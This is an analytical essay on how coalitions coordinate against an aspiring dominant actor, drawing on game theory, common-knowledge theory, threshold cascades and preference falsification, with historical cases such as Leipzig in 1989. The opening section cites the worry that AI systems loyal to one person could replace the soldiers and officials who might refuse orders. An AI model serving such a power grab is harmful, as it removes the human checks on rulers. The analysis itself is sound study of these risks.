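# Common knowledge and cascade thresholds in coalitions against an aspiring dominant actor

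## What does a coalition need to know before it can act?

A coalition against an aspiring dominant actor is a group of governments, companies or other organisations that work together to stop a person, company or government from gaining power the rest could no longer check. Such a coalition can fail to form even when every potential member sees the danger, because a member that resists alone suffers for it and achieves nothing. Each member waits until it expects enough of the others to act, so they may all keep waiting. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Two bodies of theory deal with it: models of how many people must attack a ruler before the ruler falls, and the theory of common knowledge, which is about what people know of one another's knowledge.

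Work on AI has renewed interest in this question. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. That would remove a check on rulers, and much would then depend on whoever else holds power. Forethought hopes that a broad enough consensus would let powerful actors keep each other in check.

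### A game with five members

In a simple model, five AI holders (governments, companies or groups that control capable AI) could form a coalition against a sixth actor that is trying to become too powerful for anyone to stop. Each of the five decides whether to resist without seeing what the others decide. Resisting subtracts 0.6 from a holder's payoff whatever happens. If at least three resist, the bid for dominance fails and each resister gains 1, for a net payoff of 0.4. A holder that doesn't resist gets 0 whether or not the bid fails.

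| | Fewer than two others resist | Two or more others resist |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

If all five members resist, none will drop out, because doing so would reduce its payoff from 0.4 to 0. If nobody resists, no member will start alone, because its payoff would fall from 0 to −0.6. Both outcomes are stable, but all five members are better off when they all resist. No outcome in between is stable. For example, if exactly three resist, the other two would each gain 0.4 by joining, and if only one resists, it would gain 0.6 by quitting.

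A member's choice depends on how likely it thinks success is. If it puts the chance at *p*, its expected gain from resisting is 0.4*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.6. That is a gain of 0.1 at 70% and a loss of 0.1 at 50%. So it resists only if it puts the chance of success at 60% or more.

That 60% applies to the resistance as a whole and not to any single partner. A member needs two allies out of four. If it thinks the four decide independently, then a 45% chance for each is enough, because the chance that at least two of them resist is then about 61%. If it thinks the four are watching each other and will all move or all sit still, it needs to be 60% sure of the whole bloc. (The number of others a member waits for is its threshold. Here everyone has the same one, and the more interesting case of mixed thresholds comes later.)

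The game is a small version of a standard one. In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007), an attacker gets 1 − *c* if the regime falls and −*c* if it survives, and anyone who abstains gets 0. The regime falls when the share of people attacking reaches its strength. In the five-member case, *c* is 0.6 and the strength is three fifths. Economists still use this set-up, as in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025), which has the same three payoffs and a policymaker who sees how many people attack before deciding whether to give way. Members face a coordination problem only when the opponent is of intermediate strength. If one resister could stop the sixth actor, every member would resist regardless of the others, and if five were too few, none would.

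This analysis depends heavily on the assumption that only participants gain, but stopping a would-be hegemon seems likely to benefit bystanders too. If bystanders also receive the full 1 when the resistance succeeds, "all resist" is no longer stable, since any one member could leave, let the other four resist, and collect 1 instead of 0.4. The stable outcomes in which resistance succeeds now have exactly three resisters, each of whom knows that the effort would collapse without it, and the members disagree over which two get to stay out. In *Rational Ritual*, a book on ceremonies and coordination, Chwe (2001) separates free riding from coordination because free riders need new incentives, while would-be coordinators only need to know about each other. He adds that punishing free riders is itself a coordination problem, because people usually want to join in only if others do. Evidence on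 whether bystanders do gain, and whether that stops them from taking part, comes later.

### Knowing about the threat and knowing about the others

A member has to learn that the threat is real and that enough others will act on it. It gains by acting only if the threat is real and at least two others join, so its chance of gaining is the chance that the threat is real times the chance that at least two others join if it is. A member that is certain of the threat needs to be 60% sure of its allies, and one that is 80% sure of the threat needs to be 75% sure of them. Better intelligence about the sixth actor is therefore not always enough. A member that sees only a 50% chance of enough allies joining will stay out even if it has perfect proof of the threat. The psychologist Kyle Thomas, speaking in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge*, distinguishes altruism, where the difficulty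 is motivation, from coordination, where people have to work out what their partners believe.

How a message arrives can matter as much as its content. Suppose an inspector finds proof that the sixth actor has begun disabling the other five actors' means of stopping it, and wants to share the proof with all five.

The inspector could send the proof to the five members in separate letters, without telling any of them who else has it. The proof would then be shared knowledge, since all five have it, but to each member it would look like private knowledge. Suppose a recipient guesses that each of the others had a 30% chance of getting a letter. Even if it assumes that everyone with a letter will resist, the chance of at least two allies is only about 35%, so it stays out. The other four make the same calculation and stay out as well.

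The inspector could instead list the recipients at the bottom of each letter. Every member would then know that the others were sent the proof, but might still doubt that they opened the letter and read the list, or that they believe everyone else did. Chwe draws the same contrast between blind and ordinary copies of an email, and treats the ordinary copy as creating common knowledge. That seems right for a party invitation, but a government about to risk an open break with a stronger power would probably want to know that its partners had read the proof. Work on approximate common knowledge, discussed later, examines how much doubt can remain while a coalition still acts.

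Or the inspector could bring all five into one room and read the proof aloud. Each member hears it and sees the others hearing it, which makes the reading a public event. It produces common knowledge, which means everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The gain from a public announcement is easiest to see when everyone already knows what is announced. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. When one of them mentions it out loud, they all learn that the others know too.

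Even meeting in one room may not be enough, because common knowledge of the threat leaves both stable outcomes possible. Angeletos and colleagues get their two equilibria, everyone attacks and no one attacks, precisely when all the players commonly know how strong the regime is. Five members can leave the room with full common knowledge of the danger, each correctly expecting the rest to do nothing. Members also have to show openly that they are willing to act. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) describes the obvious method for a small group, which is to gather the members and have them declare face to face that they will take part. These declarations are fairly believable in the five-member game, because a member that plans to stay out gets 0 whatever the others do and has no reason to lie. But a member does have a reason to promise and then stay out if bystanders share the winnings,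 or if it secretly sides with the sixth actor.

### Lewis and Aumann on common knowledge

David Hume wrote in 1740 about people needing to know what to expect from one another, and the sociologist Morris Friedell worked out a mathematical treatment of common knowledge in the late 1960s. But later writers mostly start from the accounts of the philosopher David Lewis, in his 1969 book *Convention*, and the game theorist Robert Aumann.

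Lewis's definition, which Vromen (2023) quotes in full in *Reasoning with reasons*, starts with an event, such as the announcement in the room, and sets three conditions. First, everyone has reason to believe that the announcement took place. Second, the announcement gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it took place. Third, it gives everyone reason to believe the fact in question, here that the threat is real. A delegate who hears the announcement therefore has reason to believe in the threat. She also has reason to believe that the other four heard it and, if they reason as she does, that they too have reason to believe in the threat. They can reason the same way about her, she can see that they can, and so on.

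The condition "if they reason as she does" may not hold in a coalition. Lewis assumed that the people involved share, or nearly share, standards of inference and background information, and Vromen points out that Lewis never formally proved the step that relies on this. Two governments with different background information could hear the same announcement and draw different conclusions, and then neither would have reason to believe that the other now sees a threat.

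Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge", because what he had defined comes with "no assurance that it will be knowledge, or even that it will be true". Forged proof read out convincingly in that room would coordinate the five just as well as real proof.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge between two people using a list of possible states of the world. The list starts with the true state and every state that one person cannot tell apart from it. Next come the states that the other person cannot tell apart from any of those, and so on, alternating between the two people until there are no new states to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state on the list.

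The separate letters fail this test. Suppose there are just two members, A and B, and both got a letter. A cannot rule out that only A got one. In that case, B would have no letter and could not rule out that there is no threat. A state with no threat is therefore two steps from the actual one, so the threat is not common knowledge, although A and B both know about it. An announcement that they hear together removes the states in which only one of them heard, so this chain of possibilities cannot start.

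Aumann wanted the definition in order to prove a theorem. If two people start from the same prior beliefs, and their current probability estimates for some event are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. In his illustration, two people with no idea how a coin is weighted each toss it once in private. One gets heads and the other tails, so they put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds and one third. Once they tell each other their estimates, both move to a half. By the same reasoning, coalition members who openly compared their estimates of the threat would learn about the threat as well as about each other. But this result depends on shared prior beliefs. Aumann himself remarks that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily about probabilities, and agreement is harder still for rival governments.

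Something can be common knowledge in Lewis's sense without being common knowledge in the stricter sense of "everyone knows that everyone knows", and so on. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Harvey Lederman in which two players look at a toy sailboat whose mast is 300 cm tall. They win money if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm, which both can easily see it is. But if their eyesight has a margin of error of 10 cm, a player who sees 300 cannot rule out that the other sees 290, and a player who sees 290 cannot rule out that the first sees 280. After twenty steps or so the chain reaches 100 cm, so "taller than 100" is not common knowledge in the strict sense. Bozdag and Roy argue that it is still common knowledge in Lewis's sense, because a person can have good reason to believe something without having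 ruled out every alternative. Estimates of a rival's strength are much rougher than estimates of a mast's height, so a coalition that waited for strict common knowledge would probably never act, but it could at least reach common knowledge in Lewis's sense.

People may not need to think an infinite series of thoughts to have common knowledge. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people follow a few layers of who knows what and otherwise rely on a sense that something is out in the open. In one study, participants watched videos of two security guards noticing a coffee spill. When the guards stood in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that one could justifiably attribute to them a belief 18 levels deep. When each guard watched from behind a bookshelf, 17.5% still agreed, though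 the figure should have been zero. This kind of error could hurt a coalition, because a member that mistakes its private knowledge for common knowledge may resist alone and lose its 0.6.

People can all notice an event without knowing that others have noticed it. De Freitas and colleagues give the case of residents who each watch an act of vandalism in their courtyard through a gap in the drapes, unable to see that their neighbors are watching too. Chwe gives an example from Egypt, where the government held the price of a loaf of bread constant for nearly thirty years. When Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. Later the government gradually shrank the loaves and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Chwe observes that people could notice their own loaf was smaller without knowing how many others had noticed. But a gradual change also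 takes less from each household at any one time than a sudden price rise, which may partly explain why people reacted less.

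## How can a few early movers start a cascade, and why does it often stall?

The five members in the earlier game all waited for the same number of others, and each chose without seeing the others' choices. Members of a real coalition would differ in how much they stood to lose, and the slower ones could usually see who had already moved. A bold government might resist alone, its example might lead a second to join, and so on down to the most cautious. Threshold models describe this kind of chain, called a cascade.

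The economist Thomas Schelling built an early threshold model to explain segregated neighbourhoods. In his 1971 model, people accept neighbours from another ethnic group up to some proportion and move out beyond it (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*). Each departure changes the proportions and may push someone else past their limit. A neighbourhood can therefore end up with almost no mixing even though its residents would have accepted some. Schelling later applied similar models to bank runs, revolutions and attendance at faculty seminars. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same preferences can lead to several different stable outcomes.

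In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter applies Schelling's idea of a threshold to any yes-or-no decision that depends on what others do, such as joining a riot or a strike. A person's threshold is the level of participation at which the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person. People with a threshold of zero, whom he calls instigators, act even if nobody else does.

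### A coalition of ten

Suppose that ten AI holders, A to J, could resist, and that each resister adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. A resister still gains 1 if the resistance succeeds, but the amount it loses by resisting, whatever the outcome, now varies: 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B, and so on up to 1.0 for J. F, which loses 0.6 as before, needs a 60% chance of success, so it joins once five others have. Each holder's threshold is the number of others it waits for: 0 for A, 1 for B, and so on up to 9 for J.

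Granovetter's rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of members acting in period t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. At the start nobody is acting, and only A has a threshold of zero, so the share rises to 10%. Two members have thresholds of 10% or lower, so the share then rises to 20%. One more member joins each period until all ten are resisting. The process stops at a fixed point, where F(r) = r and nobody else has a reason to join.

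Now suppose that resisting costs B 0.3 instead of 0.2, which raises its threshold from 1 to 2.

| Members already acting | Members willing to act if B's threshold is 1 | Members willing to act if B's threshold is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 to 9 | one more than are acting | one more than are acting |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

A resists, but B and C each wait for a second resister, so the coalition stops at one member. The average cost of resisting has risen only from 0.55 to 0.56. It would still be stable for all ten to resist, but the coalition can't reach that outcome from where it starts. If any second member resisted for any reason, the other eight would follow.

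Gaps at higher thresholds do less damage. If the holder that waits for seven others waited for eight instead, seven members would still resist, with a 70% chance of success. An aspiring dominant actor could gain much more by making resistance slightly less attractive to B, if it knew to target B.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. All of them riot, but if he swaps the person with threshold 1 for someone with threshold 2, only one person riots. He imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker watched by "solid citizens", although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

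An unbroken ladder of thresholds is also unlikely to arise by chance. Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, gives exact probabilities for a group of N members with one certain instigator, where the others' thresholds are random. If every threshold between 0 and 100% is equally likely, the probability that exactly k members end up acting is

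P(k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × k^(k−2) / N^(k−1) × (1 − k/N)^(N−k).

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 followers. The second is the probability that a given set of followers can join one after another without a break, and the third is the probability that everyone else stays out. For ten members, the formula gives a 10% chance that all ten act, a 39% chance that nobody follows the instigator, and about a 74% chance that five or fewer act.

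Granovetter did a similar calculation without guaranteeing an instigator. He imagined a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and drew crowds of 100 at random. About 37% contain no instigator, and about 14% contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%, so roughly half of the crowds produce at most one rioter. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories of rioting just because of who happened to be in each crowd.

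### Why average discontent predicts little

Evenly spread thresholds are a special case, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, or bell curve. He gave 100 people an average threshold of 25 and changed only the standard deviation, a measure of how widely thresholds spread around the average. As the standard deviation grows, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches about 12.2.

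The fixed-point rule explains the jump. With a standard deviation of 12, fewer than five people have thresholds of 5 or below, so participation stops at about four. With a standard deviation of 13, about six people do, so participation gets past five and soon reaches the large group in the middle of the bell curve. The average person is no angrier in one crowd than in the other. (Much wider spreads reduce participation again, because more people then have thresholds too high for anyone to meet.)

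A keen group can fail to act where a more reluctant one succeeds. In an example from Macy and Evtushenko, everyone has a threshold of 1, so all of them would join as soon as one other person moved, but nobody moves first. In the ten-member coalition, ten holders with a cost of 0.2 each would do nothing, while the original ten, with an average cost of 0.55, all resist.

A cascade can also stall when a coalition is split into a keen camp and a cautious one. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) compares ten evenly spaced thresholds with ten in two clusters, and the cascade can't cross the gap between the clusters. For instance, if five holders have thresholds of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 and the other five all wait for eight to resist, the keen five resist and the rest never join. A survey showing moderate willingness on average would not reveal this gap.

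It follows that inaction is poor evidence of contentment, and that a sudden uprising is poor evidence of a sudden change of heart. To predict either, an observer would need to know the whole distribution of thresholds, and people reveal their thresholds mainly by acting. (They may also hide their views on purpose, which makes matters worse.)

Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier to get around this, using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did far better than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. But Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics could not have been measured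 before the adoptions began, so this was partly prediction after the fact. An analyst trying to forecast a coalition of governments would have far fewer past cases to learn from.

### When members see only their neighbours

So far, every member has watched the whole group and weighted everyone equally. Granovetter relaxed this assumption by letting friends count double. Suppose someone with a 50% threshold is in a crowd of 100 where 48 people are rioting. The person wouldn't join if everyone counted equally, but if 15 of their 20 friends are rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and they join.

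In Granovetter's simulations, friendships mostly kept cascades from spreading. With friendships, an unbroken sequence of 100 thresholds most often produced one rioter, compared with 100 among strangers. When the sequence was missing a threshold, the riot rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

In the model in Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999), each person knows only the thresholds of their neighbours in a network, and acts only if certain that enough others will. The threshold includes the person themselves, so someone with a threshold of 3 needs two others to act, as in the five-member game.

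A textbook chapter, *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, works through one of Chwe's examples. Four holders, W, X, Y and Z, each have a threshold of 3 and are connected in a square in that order. W knows the thresholds of X and Z, so it knows that three willing members exist. But W doesn't know about Y, on the opposite corner, and Y might be unwilling to resist on any terms. If so, X and Z, which each know only about W and Y, would see too few willing partners and stay out. W can't rule out being left alone, so it stays out, and the other three reason in the same way.

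If the link between X and Y is replaced with one between X and Z, there are still four links, but W, X and Z all know each other's thresholds, and each knows that the other two do. It is therefore common knowledge among the three that they are enough, and they resist. Y knows only Z's threshold and stays out.

Chwe's members are more cautious than the holders in the numerical case because they need certainty to act, not just 60% confidence. But Chwe makes coordination easier by assuming that if several outcomes are stable, the one with the most participation happens. In the earlier game, everyone might still wait in that situation.

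Even so, the model reveals a weakness in Granovetter's result. B and C stall in the ten-member coalition because each is waiting for two others and only A has moved. If B and C knew each other's thresholds, they could see that moving together would give each of them the two others it needs. The other seven would then follow. Chwe concludes that the extreme sensitivity to early movers depends heavily on assuming that communication is never reciprocal. In Granovetter's model, later movers watch earlier ones, but two hesitating actors never tell each other their thresholds.

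Whether a coalition should rely on a few close ties or many loose ones depends on how cautious its members are. Chwe finds that strong links, between people whose contacts also know each other, work better when thresholds are low, because a small, close-knit group is enough to start. Weak links, which connect people in different circles, work better when thresholds are high and news of willingness has to reach many people. He also finds that a person's position in the network matters most for people with low thresholds. A government ready to move early may therefore move late if it doesn't know about the one or two partners it needs. In a later model, Chwe finds that networks help in exactly two ways, by letting each wave of joiners learn about earlier waves and by creating common knowledge within each wave.

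States that will never join a coalition can also stop a cascade among those that might. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping*, simulated networks in which 56% of people might act under the right conditions and the rest never would. When people joined once more than a fifth of their neighbours were active, a cascade reached nearly all of the 56% if about 5% of the population was certain to act. When they waited for more than half of their neighbours, there was no cascade, however many people were certain to act. Cascades did occur at this higher threshold if everyone was open to acting. A coalition might therefore do better if its members based their decisions on what other plausible members did and ignored states that would never join.

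### Some randomness can help

In Granovetter's model, members follow their thresholds exactly, so B would wait forever for a second resister. Macy and Evtushenko tested what happens when people follow their thresholds less strictly. In their version, the probability that a person acts rises smoothly with participation and is 50% when participation equals the person's threshold. People can also drop out after joining. At the noise level they mostly used, people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average.

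This randomness can make the outcome easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko drew groups of 100 from Granovetter's bell curve, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the value at which the jump occurs. With rigid thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With randomness added, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because sooner or later someone joined before their threshold was met and filled the gap. People also dropped out by chance, but they usually came back because so many others were active.

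When Macy and Evtushenko removed one random rung from the evenly spaced ladder, randomness made the outcomes more predictable by clustering them closer to the average, but the average stayed at about half of the group.

The effect also nearly disappears in small groups. With ten members, the standard error of participation, their measure of unpredictability, fell only from 27% to 21% after 100 rounds. Their formula suggests why. In a group of 100, a one-person gap in the thresholds leaves the next person one percentage point short, and that person still joins about 45% of the time in each round. In a group of ten, the same gap leaves the next person 10 points short, and that person joins about 12% of the time. A small group also has fewer people who might act out of turn.

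Macy and Evtushenko advise leaders of large groups to build enthusiasm and be patient, and leaders of small groups to make sure everyone shows up, "especially the instigators". A coalition of AI holders would be a small group, so it should probably not count on a lucky early mover.

### What cascade models leave out

Critics think the whole approach focuses on the wrong things. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, a blog essay about the Arab Spring, objects that models of individuals in networks leave little room for organisations, institutions, identity and trust. He argues that they focus on individuals and links because these are easy to simulate, not because anyone has found that organisations don't matter. A model of how information spreads also doesn't show that a lack of information held people back.

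A defender can reply that organisations often produce the common knowledge. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) lists Iran's Friday prayer network of 1978–79 and the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig among the historical sources of public signals. *Cascading Behavior in Networks* cites David Patel's work on Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Shiite clerics belonged to a hierarchy that could deliver similar Friday sermons in many mosques, so Shiites knew what Shiites in distant areas had heard. The Sunni religious establishment had no comparable structure, and Patel argues that this helps explain why Shiites coordinated better at the national level. Slee could answer that this account still treats a mosque only as a way to broadcast messages.

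The model's members can also be organisations. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) cites work by Reich on groups that coordinate internally, where the links that matter are between groups rather than individuals. A government or a company could then count as one member with one threshold.

Institutions can change thresholds too. If an alliance covered 0.1 of B's cost, B's threshold would fall back to 1 and all ten holders would resist. The model shows how much a promise of that help is worth, but not why B would believe it. Slee's point about trust seems right here. Granovetter says that he takes preferences as given.

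Slee also doubts that joining becomes safer as more people join, which many cascade models assume. He notes that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered. The ten-member example doesn't need this assumption, because what each holder gives up by joining stays the same however many others join, and only the chance of success rises. But if a larger coalition provoked harsher retaliation, some members might join at 50% participation and leave at 90%. Granovetter considers this case and concedes that participation might then never stabilize.

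He also cautions that threshold models promise most where there are "few institutionalized precedents and little preexisting structure". Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, likewise argues that no single formal model can capture every type of collective action. Governments that already share treaties and military commands have a good deal of structure, so a threshold model probably suits them best when a new kind of threat cuts across their existing alliances.

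## Why might nobody move when most people already see the danger?

In a threshold cascade, members can see who has acted but not what the inactive members think. Those members may also have reasons to mislead. A government that fears an aspiring dominant actor may still praise it in public and sign its agreements. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social or political pressure.

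### Private views and public ones

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, tries to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even people who led them. In his model, a government and an opposition compete for support. Each person has a private preference between 0 (entirely for the government) and 1 (entirely for the opposition), which they would express in a secret ballot. They also have a public preference, the side they openly support. Taking a side gives them a reputational payoff, which rises with the share of people on that side, and an integrity payoff, which falls as their public preference moves away from their private one.

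Kuran leaves the exact formulas open. In a simple version, the reputation payoff is the share of people on the chosen side, and the integrity payoff is 0.8 times how closely the public position matches the private one (1 for a perfect match, 0 for complete opposites). A person with private preference *x* then joins the opposition once its visible share *S* satisfies

S + 0.8x > (1 − S) + 0.8(1 − x), or S > 0.9 − 0.8x.

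Someone wholly opposed to the government waits until 10% of people openly oppose it, someone undecided waits for 50%, and a wholehearted supporter waits for 90%. Granovetter took thresholds as given, but in this model they follow from what people believe and what they would suffer for saying it.

In a country where everyone is wholly opposed to the government, everyone has a threshold of 10%, so nobody goes first and public support for the government is unanimous. If people came to believe that slightly more than 10% had defected, they would all defect. In a second country, where everyone has a private preference of 0.6, the public would look just as loyal, but it would take 42% to make them defect. Kuran measures "revolutionary potential" as the size of the change that would follow minus the size of the push needed to start it, each as a share of the largest possible change. The first country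 scores 0.9 and the second 0.58.

Kuran concludes that growing discontent can prepare a revolution but can't start one by itself. A revolution starts only when there is a change in how many opponents people expect to see, or in what they gain and lose by taking sides. In the first country, if the reward for backing the government fell by just over 0.2, people would no longer need anyone to go first. Kuran thinks something like this happened in France and Iran, where the rulers eased repression. The Shah of Iran gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians facing military tribunals, apparently to get ahead of US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign. In Petrograd in February 1917, raw recruits had replaced the Tsar's usual regiments, which were away at the front. Food queues, locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and women marching for Women's Day filled the streets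 on the same day, and the recruits' discipline collapsed when they met the crowds. The monarchy fell within four days.

Well-informed people failed to foresee these revolutions. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled Iran, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion.

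Afterwards, the same revolutions looked inevitable. People no longer had to hide their grievances, so historians found many of them. People who had joined late also claimed to have been opponents all along. According to *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car in the Soviet Union*, a blog post summarising Kuran's later article on Eastern Europe in 1989, such claims encourage more people to switch sides.

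Kuran also blames the mental shortcuts of relying on whatever information is easiest to find and expecting great events to have great causes. He cites experiments in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how predictable it had been. Training reduced this error but didn't eliminate it. Kuran admires Tocqueville for relying almost entirely on documents from before the French Revolution, but even Tocqueville called the revolution inevitable.

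Evidence about hidden preferences has a similar problem, because much of what Kuran reports about private resentment in Iran comes from accounts written after the Shah fell. He acknowledges that people who served a fallen regime have a strong incentive to say they did so only out of fear. His theory is also hard to refute, because it allows a calm country to be either close to revolt or far from it.

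Silence can mislead even a small coalition, where each government can affect the outcome, unlike the individuals Kuran describes. Suppose each member of the five-member game thinks any given partner is 60% likely to be privately willing to resist. If willing partners do resist, a member has an 82% chance of at least two allies, and it needs only 60% to join. Then the sixth actor does something alarming and nobody complains. A member that thinks a willing partner would have complained half the time must lower its estimate for each partner from 60% to 43%. Its chance of at least two allies falls to 57%, so it stays out. But if fear would have kept a willing partner quiet nine times out of ten, the correct estimates are 57% for each partner and 79% for at least two allies. All five may be willing but keep quiet out of fear, and each may then give up because the others kept quiet.

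Kuran says that citizens rarely poll one another because polling is costly and mostly benefits other people. Five governments could ask each other in private, though any of them might pass the question on to the sixth actor. *The Informational Dynamics of Regime Change* describes a computer simulation in which people raise politics with a stranger only if they think upheaval is likely enough to justify asking, and the stranger may lie. Klein and Marx (2017), in *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* ("If you go, I'll go too!"), also simulate how people form such estimates and find that less mobile societies consistently underestimate the potential for political change. If people avoid the subject because they think change is unlikely, they miss conversations that might correct them.

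### Leipzig in 1989

In June 1953, half a million East Germans joined a revolt. The regime crushed it, and there were no more mass demonstrations for 36 years. Then the people of Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December 1989. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). East Germany ceased to exist on 3 October 1990.

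The political scientist Susanne Lohmann set out her explanation in an earlier article, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), which covers 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. Each citizen knew something from experience about how bad the regime was, but not how typical that experience was. By marching, people made some of this information public. In Lohmann's theory, those who stayed at home learned from who marched and from how turnout differed from what they had expected. They discounted committed dissidents, who would march in any case, and paid more attention to people with moderate views.

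Suppose a city has 5,000 committed dissidents who will march whatever happens, and 100,000 moderates who will march only if they have personally suffered under the regime. If the regime is tolerable, 1% of moderates have suffered, and if it is rotten, 10% have. People at home should then expect about 6,000 marchers under a tolerable regime and 15,000 under a rotten one. If they see 15,000, they learn that the regime is worse than they knew, and some join the next march. The regime can weaken this effect by persuading them that the city has 14,000 committed dissidents, because they would then expect 15,000 marchers even under a tolerable regime.

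In Kuran's model, citizens know what they think of the regime and learn how many others agree, while in Lohmann's they also learn how bad the regime is. The turnout in Leipzig fits both models. Lohmann adds that the demonstrations faded as people had less left to learn from them, but they could also have faded because the protesters had won.

It is hard to tell from surveys why people marched. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig in November and December 1990, and a large percentage said they had believed that their own participation mattered. Opp's team argued that people take part because they overestimate their influence. Lohmann objects that by then the respondents knew the protests had succeeded, and doubts that they would have given the same answers after a failed revolution.

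She also shows that people may take part without overestimating their influence. In her example, a regime falls if at least three of ten people revolt, and all ten gain 1 if it falls, whether or not they took part. Each person's cost of revolting is a random number between 0 and 1 that only they know. A person revolts if their cost is lower than the chance that exactly two of the other nine revolt, which would make their own action decisive. There are three equilibria: everyone stays home, each person revolts with a probability of about 4%, or each person revolts with a probability of about 28%. The regime's chance of falling is zero in the first, about 0.5% in the second and about 57% in the third, although the people and their costs are the same. So free riding doesn't have to prevent resistance even when bystanders share the gains, but a group can easily settle into expecting no one to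 resist.

The historian Stephen Kotkin doubts that the opposition mattered much outside Poland. He argues that the communist establishment brought itself down, and that East Germany was "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". The New York Review of Books, which quotes him, criticises this view as "stridently revisionist". A bank run is also a cascade, so if Kotkin is right, the important cascade took place among officials who were watching each other.

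### Copying other people's calm

Economists usually use "informational cascade" differently from Lohmann, to mean a chain in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. A member in such a cascade copies others because it takes their choices as evidence about the danger, whereas in a threshold cascade it acts because enough others are acting to make action worthwhile.

Suppose a long line of AI holders take turns announcing whether the sixth actor is dangerous. Beforehand, each thinks danger and no danger equally likely. Each has a private intelligence report that is right 70% of the time, and a holder whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with its own report. The danger is real, but the first two reports miss it, so the first two holders announce that all is well. The third holder's report points to danger, but the holder can infer that the first two reports didn't.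 Two reports outweigh one, so it also announces that all is well. The fourth holder can tell that the third would have said this whatever its report, so it ignores the third's announcement. That leaves only its own report to weigh against the first two, so it too announces that all is well. Every later holder does the same, even if all their reports correctly point to danger.

The first two reports are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If they differ, the process restarts with the next two holders. When two reports agree, they are therefore wrong in 9 of every 58 cases, so false calm takes hold about 16% of the time, however many holders there are. If a hundred holders pooled their reports instead, the majority would almost never be wrong. Allied governments do share intelligence, which should make false calm rarer, but not if they share only their conclusions.

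A group whose members are calm because they copied each other needs different help from a group whose members see the danger and are waiting for each other. In the first group, the calm rests on only two reports, so one public report that everyone knows to be right 90% of the time would outweigh them. That report would not help five members who already see the danger. They need assurances about one another, but such assurances wouldn't move a member that sincerely thinks nothing is wrong. The two problems can also combine. If frightened governments announce that all is well, later ones may take this for an honest judgement and stop believing their own reports.

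### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room where smoke began to appear. Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay on risks from AI, gives these results:

| People in the room | Response to the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% responded |
| One student and two actors who pretended not to care | 10% responded |
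| Three students | 3 of 8 groups responded |

The students in the five groups that did nothing stayed even when the smoke made them cough. If each student in a group of three had been 75% likely to respond, independently of the others, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups.

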